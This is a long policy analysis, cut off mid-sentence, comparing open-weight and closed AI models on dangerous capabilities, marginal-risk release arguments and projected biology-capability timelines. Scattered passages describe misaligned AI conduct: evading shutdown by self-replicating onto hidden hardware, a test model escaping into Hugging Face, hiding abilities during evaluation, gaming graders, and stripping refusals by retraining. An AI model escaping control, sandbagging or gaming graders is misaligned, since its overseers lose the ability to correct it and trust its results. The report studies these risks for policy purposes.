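METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Real projects are messier. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and also when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. The human completion times also come from people new to the task, so a 12-hour horizon is closer to what a new contractor could do in 12 hours than to what an experienced team member could.

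*How to game the METR plot* argues that developers could lengthen a model's time horizon with little effort. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most in 2025, and many of those were hacking challenges or machine-learning exercises. A company such as Moonshot AI or DeepSeek could train on similar problems, and one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen the horizon.

This criticism also applies to closed developers, and OpenAI has said that it targets these skills. It affects the lag only if one side trains for these skills more than the other. The thresholds also cover hacking and machine learning, so a model trained on such tasks may have become more dangerous, even if its horizon exaggerates how well it handles other work.

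METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

### Self-replication

Self-replication means a model sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. AISI's RepliBench tests the necessary skills separately: getting resources, obtaining the model's weights, starting a copy on new hardware, and keeping that copy running.

Success on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI describes the tasks as simplified and had seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. Its trends report covers the best models as a group rather than individually, so it doesn't show whether any open-weight model reached 60%. If open-weight models' general lag of four to eight months applied to these skills too, they would have reached that level during 2026.

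A model can score well on separate skills and still often fail at a task that combines them. For example, a model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four 13% of the time. If one of those stages were stealing the model's weights, publishing the weights would remove it and raise the chance to 22%.

Anyone can copy an open-weight model, so its ability to self-replicate adds little for a person who wants more copies. Self-replication would matter more if it let an agent keep running after its operator had stopped paying for it or tried to shut it down. The agent would have to find suitable hardware and avoid detection by the hardware's owner. Kimi K3 has completed a simulated attack on a company network, but ordinary office computers couldn't run a model of its size. A smaller model could run on many more computers, though it would probably be worse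 at breaking into them.

In November 2025, METR judged that the closed model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of replicating out of control or automating AI research. It estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. Kimi K2 Thinking, released the same month, had a horizon about a third as long, so it was probably well short of a dangerous level too. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the models of late 2026, because their horizons are likely to be several times longer.

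### Help with AI research

The few results on AI research conflict on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary of METR's reports, DeepSeek-V3 was comparable to Claude 3 Opus on AI research tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 was similar to GPT-4o. Claude 3 Opus was about ten months older than DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4o was about eight months older than DeepSeek-R1. Both lags are roughly four months longer than those in the table above, which suggests that DeepSeek's models were weaker at research than at software tasks in general.

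Some 2026 results look much better for open-weight models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 led all models on PostTrainBench, where an agent has to improve a small language model by training it further. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Kimi K3 level with Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI calculations run efficiently on a chip. Both are narrow engineering tasks with measurable goals, which models tend to do best on. Kimi K3 failed at a larger task, rebuilding the biological tool RFdiffusion3.

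Research also involves choosing which experiments to run and interpreting unclear results. The best evidence about this comes from inside a company, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment drew on confidential information, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

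Downloading an equally capable model would not be enough to get the same effect, because Anthropic also has experienced researchers, unpublished methods and enough computing power to test many ideas. A well-funded competitor might have all of these, and a strong open-weight model could then speed up its research considerably.

A model far below the threshold for automated AI research could still make biological or cyber misuse easier. A lone actor could use its research skills to remove refusals from other open-weight models or to restore knowledge filtered from their training data.

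### Whether OpenAI's 2025 reasoning still holds

OpenAI left self-improvement out of its worst-case study of gpt-oss because it considered the model far from its High threshold and didn't expect modest further training to change that. It was reasonable to consider the model far from High, because a model that fails half of all 45-minute tasks is a poor substitute for the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's definition of that threshold.

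If the estimate of about 12 hours is roughly right, Kimi K3.1 Pro's time horizon is around 16 times that of gpt-oss. That is long enough that a developer would need to test the model before concluding that it falls below the threshold. It wouldn't establish that the model meets the threshold, because an engineer's value also depends on knowing the project and noticing mistakes that no automatic test would catch.

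The second part of OpenAI's reasoning has also weakened. Post-training alone made GLM-5.3 far better at exploit development, which uses many of the same programming skills as AI research. It is not known whether a smaller effort could produce a similar gain in research ability.

No developer or institute appears to have published an assessment of whether GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro meets either company's AI research threshold. A useful assessment would test the model, both as released and after further training, on long, loosely specified research projects. It would also need to measure how much the model speeds up experienced researchers, since OpenAI defines its High threshold by that effect.

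## Developers' claims that a release adds little risk

Developers of open-weight models often justify a release by arguing that it adds little to the help people can already get elsewhere. This can be true of each release even as open-weight models as a group move past a danger threshold.

### The marginal-risk argument

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) measures the marginal risk of open models relative to closed models and older technologies such as web search. If these already give a malicious user the same help, withholding another open model prevents little harm and mainly hurts people who would have used it well.

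Those losses can be substantial. A hospital or bank can run an open model without sending private data to another company. Researchers can study its internals and repeat an experiment years later, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire old ones. Open models also let more people decide what counts as acceptable model behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues add caveats, including that weights alone don't reveal a model's training data.

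Open-weight models also help defenders. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because American commercial models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hall also quotes a recent version of the marginal-risk argument from Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people from getting comparable models elsewhere.

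Kapoor and colleagues don't assume that marginal risk is low. They propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

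"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven published studies of misuse against its framework for assessing the risk that open models add, and found six incomplete. The biosecurity study, for example, neither established the existing risk nor gave evidence that open models added to it. Such gaps leave the added risk unmeasured, so they don't show that a release is safe.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, but a low one from automated searches for software flaws. The second finding assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that AI wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3's exploit results are a good reason to redo the cybersecurity analysis.

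### What developers said at release

In 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the Llama releases partly on competitive grounds. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes him as writing that releasing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage over the next best models". He also argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors in check. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute replied in TIME that not all large actors are benevolent. Zuckerberg's argument is also stronger for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, because extra computing power does little to stop a pathogen that is already spreading.

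OpenAI made the marginal-risk argument most explicitly. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss posed "a minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models". They treated this comparison as more important than in OpenAI's earlier releases because the company couldn't intervene after publishing the weights. But being unable to correct a mistake is equally a reason to be stricter about absolute risk.

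They also acknowledged that they had measured marginal risk only by test scores. Two models with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to run or retrain, and in how often they invent facts. For instance, some people who lack the hardware to run DeepSeek-R1 could run the larger gpt-oss model.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for comparing its model against a baseline that keeps changing, and for deciding without external oversight. Outside reviewers improved the study's methods but had no say over the release. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

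Chinese developers often gave outsiders even less to check:

- DeepSeek published its safety assessment of R1 eight months after the release.
- Moonshot AI published no safety assessment with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026.
- Z.ai reported no cyber or safeguard results with GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

The marginal risk of these models may have been low, but their developers didn't publish the evidence needed to show it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that developers may currently have little incentive to be open about how they manage risk.

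Practice improved later in 2026, when British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released and Z.ai gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. Early access gives defenders time to prepare, though it doesn't change what everyone can eventually download.

### Policies that take rivals' models into account

Some companies' safety policies compare a new model with what already exists. Besides its "uniquely enable" test for critical risk, the first version of Meta's (2025) framework covered only outcomes that people couldn't already achieve "with existing tools and resources". Each dangerous open model released by a rival could count as an existing tool, and so could have narrowed what Meta's policy covered.

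The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, largely closes this gap. It compares outcomes with what people could do with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". The High level now applies to any model that could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, even if other models could too. Meta still tests comparable models for context, and the definition of the Critical level still includes "uniquely enable".

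OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic may also cite marginal risk when it decides to proceed.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends more testing the closer a model is to the closed frontier, and says that releases well below it "only warrant lighter-touch measures". But that frontier keeps advancing, and OpenAI has rated Astra Critical in cyber, so an open model could be well below Astra and still be dangerous.

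The same document also sets fixed limits. It recommends that developers suspend the release of any model that crosses a "red line". It also recommends treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one, because open models lack most safeguards. These limits would apply even to a dangerous model well behind the frontier, but they would work only if the lighter testing is thorough enough to detect the danger.

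### What Meta now releases openly

Meta's position on open release has changed more than once. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had said the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". By August 2026, he was warning about a few companies or governments controlling advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model for personal computers, on the day he gave this warning.

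In October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model met the company's thresholds for release. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, but users can undo such training. The company put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report later.

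Muse Spark Open runs on two high-end desktop Macs. Even if a model like this scored no higher than existing open models, it could add risk by reaching people who can't use data-centre equipment.

Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that an independent board will approve Meta's safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. This would limit the gradual build-up of risk only if the criteria don't loosen whenever a rival releases a stronger model.

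### How small increases add up

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50% on a test of dangerous capability, and experts agree that 63% marks the danger threshold. Five developers then release models in turn, each 3 points better than the last:

| Release | Score (%) | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 56 | 3 | 6 |
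| Third | 59 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 62 | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 65 | 3 | 15 |

Each of the five releases adds only 3 points, so every developer can truthfully describe its model as a marginal improvement. On a test of about 100 questions, a gain that small could easily be due to chance. But together the releases raise the score by 15 points and past the threshold, although no developer decided to publish a model that scored 15 points higher than the one before it.

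The danger may also grow faster than the scores. If a project has ten steps and the score is the chance of getting each one right, the chance of completing the whole project rises from 0.1% at a score of 50% to 1.3% at 65%, almost 14 times as high. No single release multiplies that chance by more than about 1.8. Real projects are more complicated, partly because people can retry a failed step, but the example shows why a small gain in score needn't mean a small gain in risk.

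Something similar may have happened on SecureBio's molecular biology test. Kimi K3 scored 15 points higher in 2026 than a search product apparently based on DeepSeek-R1 did in 2025, though the versions of the test may differ.

Wallace and colleagues called gpt-oss's marginal risk minimal and warned of this problem in the same paper. Z.ai and Concordia AI give a similar warning and recommend that developers regularly review the cumulative trend.

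A defender of the fifth release could correctly reply that nobody can recall the first four, so withholding the fifth would prevent only the last 3 points. But releasing the fifth model also makes it the baseline for the sixth, whose developer can then make the same argument from 65%.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the total cost

In 2025, after Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, Ryan Greenblatt estimated how many deaths would result from having open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. His estimate was around 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if nobody published such models and closed models had good safeguards. This is an average over possible outcomes. Most years might have no such deaths, while a rare pandemic could kill millions.

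Greenblatt used COVID-19 as a guide, putting its death toll at about 30 million. He guessed that the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points or some chance of deadlier outbreaks. He considered the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many competent people would attempt an attack and whether one widely reported attack would inspire others.

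He valued the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large. Even so, he thought such releases would probably do more good than harm, because they could reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control. Outside safety researchers can retrain open models and study their internals, and the models make the public more aware of what AI can do.

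This conclusion depends on how dangerous he expects future AI to be. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. With a population of 8 billion, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Open releases would make up for 100,000 deaths in a year if they lowered that total by one part in 16,000. Someone who expected AI to kill only 0.1% of humanity would need a reduction of one part in 80.

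Greenblatt didn't campaign for such releases, and he thought a company that made one would be acting aggressively and unilaterally. He also expected open weights to become harmful overall once models could speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.5, replicate on their own, or significantly speed up bioweapons research. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that the best closed models may already be near the threshold for algorithmic progress, so his 2025 judgement may not apply to open models that catch up with those closed models.

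Readers questioned both the benefits and the drawbacks of releasing models. One objected that safety researchers had barely used the large DeepSeek models and mostly worked with much smaller ones, so developers could support most safety research without releasing their most capable models. The reply was that researchers would probably use larger models as the tools improved.

Another reader pointed out that terrorists already have cheap ways to cause great damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of potential bioterrorists reduces the risk substantially, but he thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to support his estimate. A third reader found the 0.1% figure too low.

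Another concern, outside the bioterrorism estimate, was that a model might hide its abilities during testing, and that its developer might then release it without realising it could spread by itself.

The later laboratory trial with beginners makes it less likely that models from mid-2025 had reached the level Greenblatt was considering. It is little evidence of how much harm would result once a model does reach that level.

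### When to use each comparison

Greenblatt's figure is for deaths from all such models together, not from any one release. The first open model to give amateurs significant help could account for most of those deaths. Once several equally capable models were public, withholding another would prevent few deaths.

Judging a release by the risk it adds is appropriate when one developer is deciding whether to publish a model and people can already download an equally dangerous one. Similarity to a closed model isn't enough, because access to the closed model may be restricted. GLM-5.3 built exploits about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. A fair comparison would also give the new model and the existing open model the same further training and take into account how easy each is to run.

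Absolute comparison suits the first open model to approach a threshold, because no public equivalent exists. It is also the better test for governments and industry bodies, because their rules can affect a whole series of releases. In the worked example, a rule covering all five developers could prevent the full 15-point rise. A national rule would achieve less if capable developers abroad kept publishing, as Stoica argues.

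A developer should first compare its model with a threshold that doesn't move when rivals release stronger models. If the model is clearly below that threshold, the developer doesn't need to argue that the release adds little risk. If the model may be above it, that argument can support a release only when an equally dangerous open model is already public. At the end of 2026, another open model that builds exploits as well as GLM-5.3 might add little risk, but the first open model to complete full network attacks as reliably as the best closed models could add a great deal.

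## Projecting when open-weight models match systems given biological safeguards

By January 2026, eight months after Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, open-weight models had probably caught up with the first closed models to receive strong biological safeguards. They have since caught up with stronger 2026 closed models on routine laboratory knowledge. They still trail those models on rare expertise but will likely match them by mid-2027.

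### The calculation

The projected date is a sum of four terms:

*M* = *S* + *L* + *B* − *F*

- *M* is the date on which an open-weight model matches a given closed model in biology.
- *S* is the date on which the closed model came out with its safeguards.
- *L* is the general diffusion lag.
- *B* is the extra time that open-weight models need in biology. It is negative if they catch up faster there than elsewhere.
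- *F* is the time that a determined group could save by training an open-weight model further.

The simplest version uses only *S* and *L*. Most estimates of the general lag fall between 3 and 10 months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, so open-weight models would match it between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, so they would match it between October 2025 and May 2026.

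*S* is the only exact term, but for both systems it marks a precaution, not proof of danger.

### The correction for biology

Open-weight models could take longer to catch up with closed models in biology than in general. Their developers may have filtered hazardous material out of the training data, or concentrated on programming, where progress attracts customers and raises public benchmark scores. But closed developers can also hold back in biology, which makes their models easier to catch there and lowers *B*. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* attributes that model's relative weakness on biological threats partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training.

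Kimi K3 is the best model for estimating *B* because several groups have tested it on biology. By Raschka's count, it was 95 days behind in general ability on release. UK AISI and CAISI expected its weights to be released by 27 July 2026, 95 days after GPT-5.5 came out. If Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5 in general ability, *B* depends on whether it matched an older or a newer closed model in biology.

Biology results differ on how capable Kimi-K3 is. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* puts it close to Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of drug research and large-scale biological data. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench leaderboard* puts it slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, 72.6% to 71.1%.

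| Test | Closed model that Kimi K3 matched | Implied value of *B* (months) |
|---|---|---|
| BioMysteryBench | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | About −2 |
| SecureBio's molecular biology test | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | About 0 |
| LatchBio's tests | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 to 3 |
| SecureBio's World-Class Biology | Still behind GPT-5.5 in November | More than 3 |

LatchBio also found a reason to distrust high scores. Its staff read some of the 2,544 records of Kimi K3's work and saw the model spend much of its time guessing what a "grader" wanted, even when there was none. A model trained to satisfy graders may do better on any automatically marked test than it would when helping a person with a real problem.

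A small comparison with a human judge was more favourable to the open models. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist graded models' reports on a method for preparing clinical samples. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85% at their maximum effort setting, against 75% for Claude Opus 5 at high effort. Kimi K3 also scored 75% at high effort. This is weak evidence because it comes from one question and one judge, but it gives no sign that open models are far behind in biology.

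The lag in cybersecurity also helps estimate the correction. Epoch AI put the general lag at four months in May, and Barry later found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, which is two to three months longer. A middle value of two months for *B* fits both that difference and the LatchBio result. The low end is −2 months, based on BioMysteryBench. The high end is five months, because World-Class Biology suggests a lag of up to 11 months behind GPT-5.2, compared with a middle general lag of six.

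### The allowance for further training

The gpt-oss study gives some idea of *F*. After Wallace and colleagues removed refusals and added web browsing, biology training raised scores by only 0.3 to 4.6 percentage points. Converting those points into months is difficult because the measured pace of progress varies. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the score rose from 43.8% for o3 in April 2025 to 52.0% for GPT-5.5 a year later, or about 0.7 points a month. At that pace, a 4.6-point gain takes almost seven months. But on World-Class Biology, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 by about nine points after only two months. At that pace, the same gain takes about one month.

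An allowance of zero to three months, with a middle value of one month, is therefore a judgement. It should be larger for a model whose developer filtered its training data, because retraining can restore much of what filtering removes. In that case *F* would cancel part of *B*.

| Term | Low (months) | Middle (months) | High (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General lag, *L* | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Biology correction, *B* | −2 | 2 | 5 |
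| Further training, *F* | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The middle values give a total lag of 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 months. Adding up all the extremes would exaggerate the uncertainty, because a short general lag need not coincide with a low biology correction and a large gain from training. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives √(3² + 4² + 2²) ≈ 5.4 months on the early side and √(4² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 5.1 months on the late side. The range is then about 2 to 12 months.

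By this projection, open-weight models would match Claude Opus 4 between July 2025 and May 2026, with a middle estimate of December 2025. They would match ChatGPT agent between September 2025 and July 2026, with a middle estimate of February 2026.

### Whether the 2025 level has been matched

The strongest evidence of a match is the independent evaluation that found Kimi K2.5 similar to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in dual-use capabilities. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, eight months after Opus 4 and six months after ChatGPT agent. Both intervals fall within the simple range of 3 to 10 months. They are also close to the middle estimate of seven months, but this is a weaker test of the method because that estimate draws on 2026 results that forecasters didn't have in 2025.

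GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 carried the same kinds of safeguards as the first two systems. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards for GPT-5.2 as largely the same. OpenAI also treats GPT-5.2-Codex as High in biology, "like other recent models", according to the *GPT-5.2-Codex system card*. Anthropic kept Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at ASL-3. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* calls the decision for Opus 4.5 non-trivial.

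Because GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 were newer than Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, an open-weight model could have reached the mid-2025 level before January. The gpt-oss study is the main evidence against a match as early as August 2025, because the trained model was still weaker than o3 overall. No one has published a detailed biological assessment of an open-weight model released between August and January, so the match can't be dated more precisely.

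GLM-5.2 adds some support. CAISI judged it level with GPT-5.2 overall but ran no dedicated test of biological capability. Its science tests did include FrontierScience, which has olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and GPT-5.5 79.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. These are academic problems, though, so the scores are only weak evidence of ability in laboratory work.

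GLM-5.2's virology score is more relevant. The model scored 56.4% on the text-only version of the VCT, compared with o3's 43.8% on the full test. Expert virologists scored about the same on both versions, at 21.1% and 22.1%, so the text-only version doesn't seem much easier for people. It may be easier for models, which often struggle with images, but a lead of more than 12 points allows for some difference in difficulty.

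Open-weight models have therefore very probably matched the 2025 systems in what they know and can explain. It is much less certain that they have reached a dangerous level, because nobody showed that the 2025 systems had reached one. Models of that generation made no clear difference to how well beginners performed in a laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models give better advice, but did not establish whether an open-weight model with test scores similar to Opus 4's would guide a beginner better than Opus 4 did.

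### What forecasters expected

A week after Anthropic released Opus 4, Adler (2025) warned in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* that a freely downloadable model with the same biological abilities would probably follow soon. Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, pointed to DeepSeek-R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 four months after o1's preview. He also argued that Anthropic had no secret technique, so other developers with enough data and chips could build a similar model.

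Adler gave no date, and he thought the four-month comparison was imperfect because companies hold back finished models for different lengths of time and a rival might already have had an unannounced model as capable as Opus 4. A four-month gap would have put a match in September 2025, but the first documented match took eight months. He was right that a matching model would come soon and that it could come from a developer outside American jurisdiction.

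It is harder to judge Adler's larger claim that widely accessible systems would soon help ordinary people make dangerous biological weapons. He acknowledged that Anthropic might have overestimated Opus 4, that few people want to cause such harm, and that getting laboratory materials might be harder than expected. The laboratory trial has since made it more plausible that Anthropic overestimated Opus 4.

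The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. One of these capabilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). OpenAI's o3 had done that by April 2025, within months of the survey.

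The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. This doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%, because experts who thought the test was at least five years from being solved may have assumed that a model able to solve it would also be far more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be.

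In another of the survey's scenarios, AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median estimate of the yearly risk in that case was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if governments required DNA companies to screen orders and customers, and AI companies kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks. An equally capable open-weight model cannot meet the last condition. No published trial has shown AI helping that large a share of non-experts succeed, so the experts' later dates could still prove right for this capability.

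A blogger made a third forecast soon after GPT-5's release in August 2025. Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* gives median dates for four levels of help, two of which correspond closely to the developers' thresholds.

| Help from AI | Forecast date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, with known weapons | Already passed | OpenAI had reported that o3 could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat |
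| Novices, with known weapons | Late 2025 | Anthropic judged that its models could do this by about June 2026 |
| Experts, with novel weapons | Late 2026 | Anthropic judged in September, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short |
| Novices, with novel weapons | Early 2028 | No developer has reported it |

These dates were much closer than the experts', though the second was about half a year early if Anthropic's judgement is the standard. For help with novel weapons, the forecast was based partly on METR's time horizons. The forecast was that a model would succeed at eight-hour software tasks half the time by about April 2026, and more reliably by December. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. The time horizon therefore rose faster than forecast, but the biological threshold it was meant to indicate was still unconfirmed in September.

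The same article reports that users of a forecasting platform gave a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system before the end of 2025, although it had activated ASL-3 safeguards that May. The forecasters may have required a firm judgement that a model had crossed the threshold. Safeguards activated as a precaution are easily confused with such a finding, so a forecast about when open-weight models will match these systems needs to specify which one it uses as the benchmark.

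Forecasts of test scores were too late, by years in the survey's case, while the forecast of help to novices was somewhat early. The calculation for *M* predicts when models will have similar test scores, so its dates will probably come before any equivalent help to people.

### Matching the closed models of 2026

The next level is the performance of closed models that outscored human experts on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat every individual expert on each test, except one person who had answered only two questions on the World-Class Biology test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already beaten every expert on the virology test.

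Three SecureBio specialists also spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. They likened its experimental plans to ambitious postdoctoral projects. It once proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a study that had not yet been published. It also misread a paper and defended the mistake until someone pointed it out. SecureBio thought the model's reluctance to give practical detail probably limited its value to novices. That limit would not apply to an equally capable open-weight model.

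GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations on 26 June, was stronger. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, although they still had to supply judgement. OpenAI treats the model as High capability in biology. Anthropic had made its firmer judgement about known weapons by June, so an open-weight model matching this level would be more significant than one matching Opus 4.

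Kimi K3 is the strongest open-weight model with published scores on both of the tests that allow a fair comparison (all figures are percentages):

| Test | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.5, April version | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 59.3 | 56.2 | About 60 |
| World-Class Biology | 47.9 | 53.2 | 68 |

On molecular biology, Kimi K3 matched a closed model only a month older, but it trailed that model by 20 points on World-Class Biology. The gap to GPT-5.5 may also be larger than the table shows. SecureBio's later report puts GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. The table's lower score for GPT-5.5 comes from the version SecureBio tested before release.

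The same ranges for *L*, *B* and *F* give these dates:

| Closed model | Release | Range for a match | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | June 2026 to April 2027 | November 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | August 2026 to June 2027 | January 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | January to November 2027 | June 2027 |

Part of the first two ranges has already passed. None of the 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's November comparison matched GPT-5.5 on World-Class Biology. An open-weight model is therefore likely to match GPT-5.5 on all four tests between December 2026 and April 2027, and GPT-5.6 Sol by June 2027. The comparison did not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, so that model may already have matched GPT-5.5 without anyone having measured it.

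These dates depend most on which test defines a match. On routine laboratory knowledge alone, an open-weight model matched GPT-5.5 in July 2026, so changing the test moves the date by at least three months, even with the same closed model and general lag.

### The possibility of a sudden jump

The calculation assumes fairly steady progress, but SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns that a model could become dangerously capable in biology as unexpectedly as Claude Mythos Preview did in cyber. SecureBio bases this warning on the relationship between models' cyber and biological abilities, and on the rise in its Bio Capabilities Index.

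SecureBio expects such a jump to be harder to recognise in biology, because a plan does harm only if the user can carry it out in a laboratory. Danger is therefore likely to increase gradually with the amount of help a model gives, with no single clear threshold. The index alone can't prove that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, since it includes no trials with people.

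The latest results show uneven progress. GPT-5.6 Sol's nine-point gain on World-Class Biology was large for two months. But SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct step change in OpenAI's newest flagship. The model scored about 61% on the VCT, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, but did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. It also scored about 61% on a revised virology test that makes shortcuts harder, so shortcuts probably don't explain its high score.

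A jump in a closed model's capability would set a new starting date, *S*, for the more dangerous level. The lag would not necessarily grow, and it did not with GLM-5.3 in exploit development. A similar post-training effort in biology could make an open-weight model improve faster than its general scores suggest. But a closed developer's advance could depend on private laboratory data, which would be harder to copy.

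Authorities can still restrict a closed model after its release, but they cannot recall published weights. SecureBio writes that the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable, and that the company then withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions.

### What would refute the projection

The projection would be wrong if no open-weight model had matched GPT-5.6 Sol on SecureBio's four knowledge tests by the end of June 2027, even after developers removed the open-weight model's refusals and did serious further training. That would suggest either that open-weight models' biology ability lags their general ability by more than the five months allowed for here, or that open-weight development has slowed overall. Comparing the same models' general scores would show which explanation is right.

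A fair test would use the same questions and graders for open-weight models and safeguarded systems. It would also have to correct for refusals, which lower some newer closed models' scores on the Bio Capabilities Index. SecureBio already has much of what it would need to run this test, since its public dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies.

Testing Kimi K3.1 Pro would provide the earliest check on these estimates. If it scored about 68% on World-Class Biology and matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the other three tests, the lag would be just over four months, and the middle estimate of seven months would be too long. If it scored no higher than Kimi K3, despite its large gains in general ability, the biology correction would need to increase.

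## How long a lag would have to be for society to prepare

A large software company can do much of its preparation in four to seven months, which is roughly how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Volunteer software projects need longer, and most biological defences take years. By rough estimates, governments would need a lag of about three years to finish most of their biological defences.

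A lag protects people only if it is longer than the defence time and defenders use it. The months of exposure, when anyone can download the capability but the protection isn't ready, are

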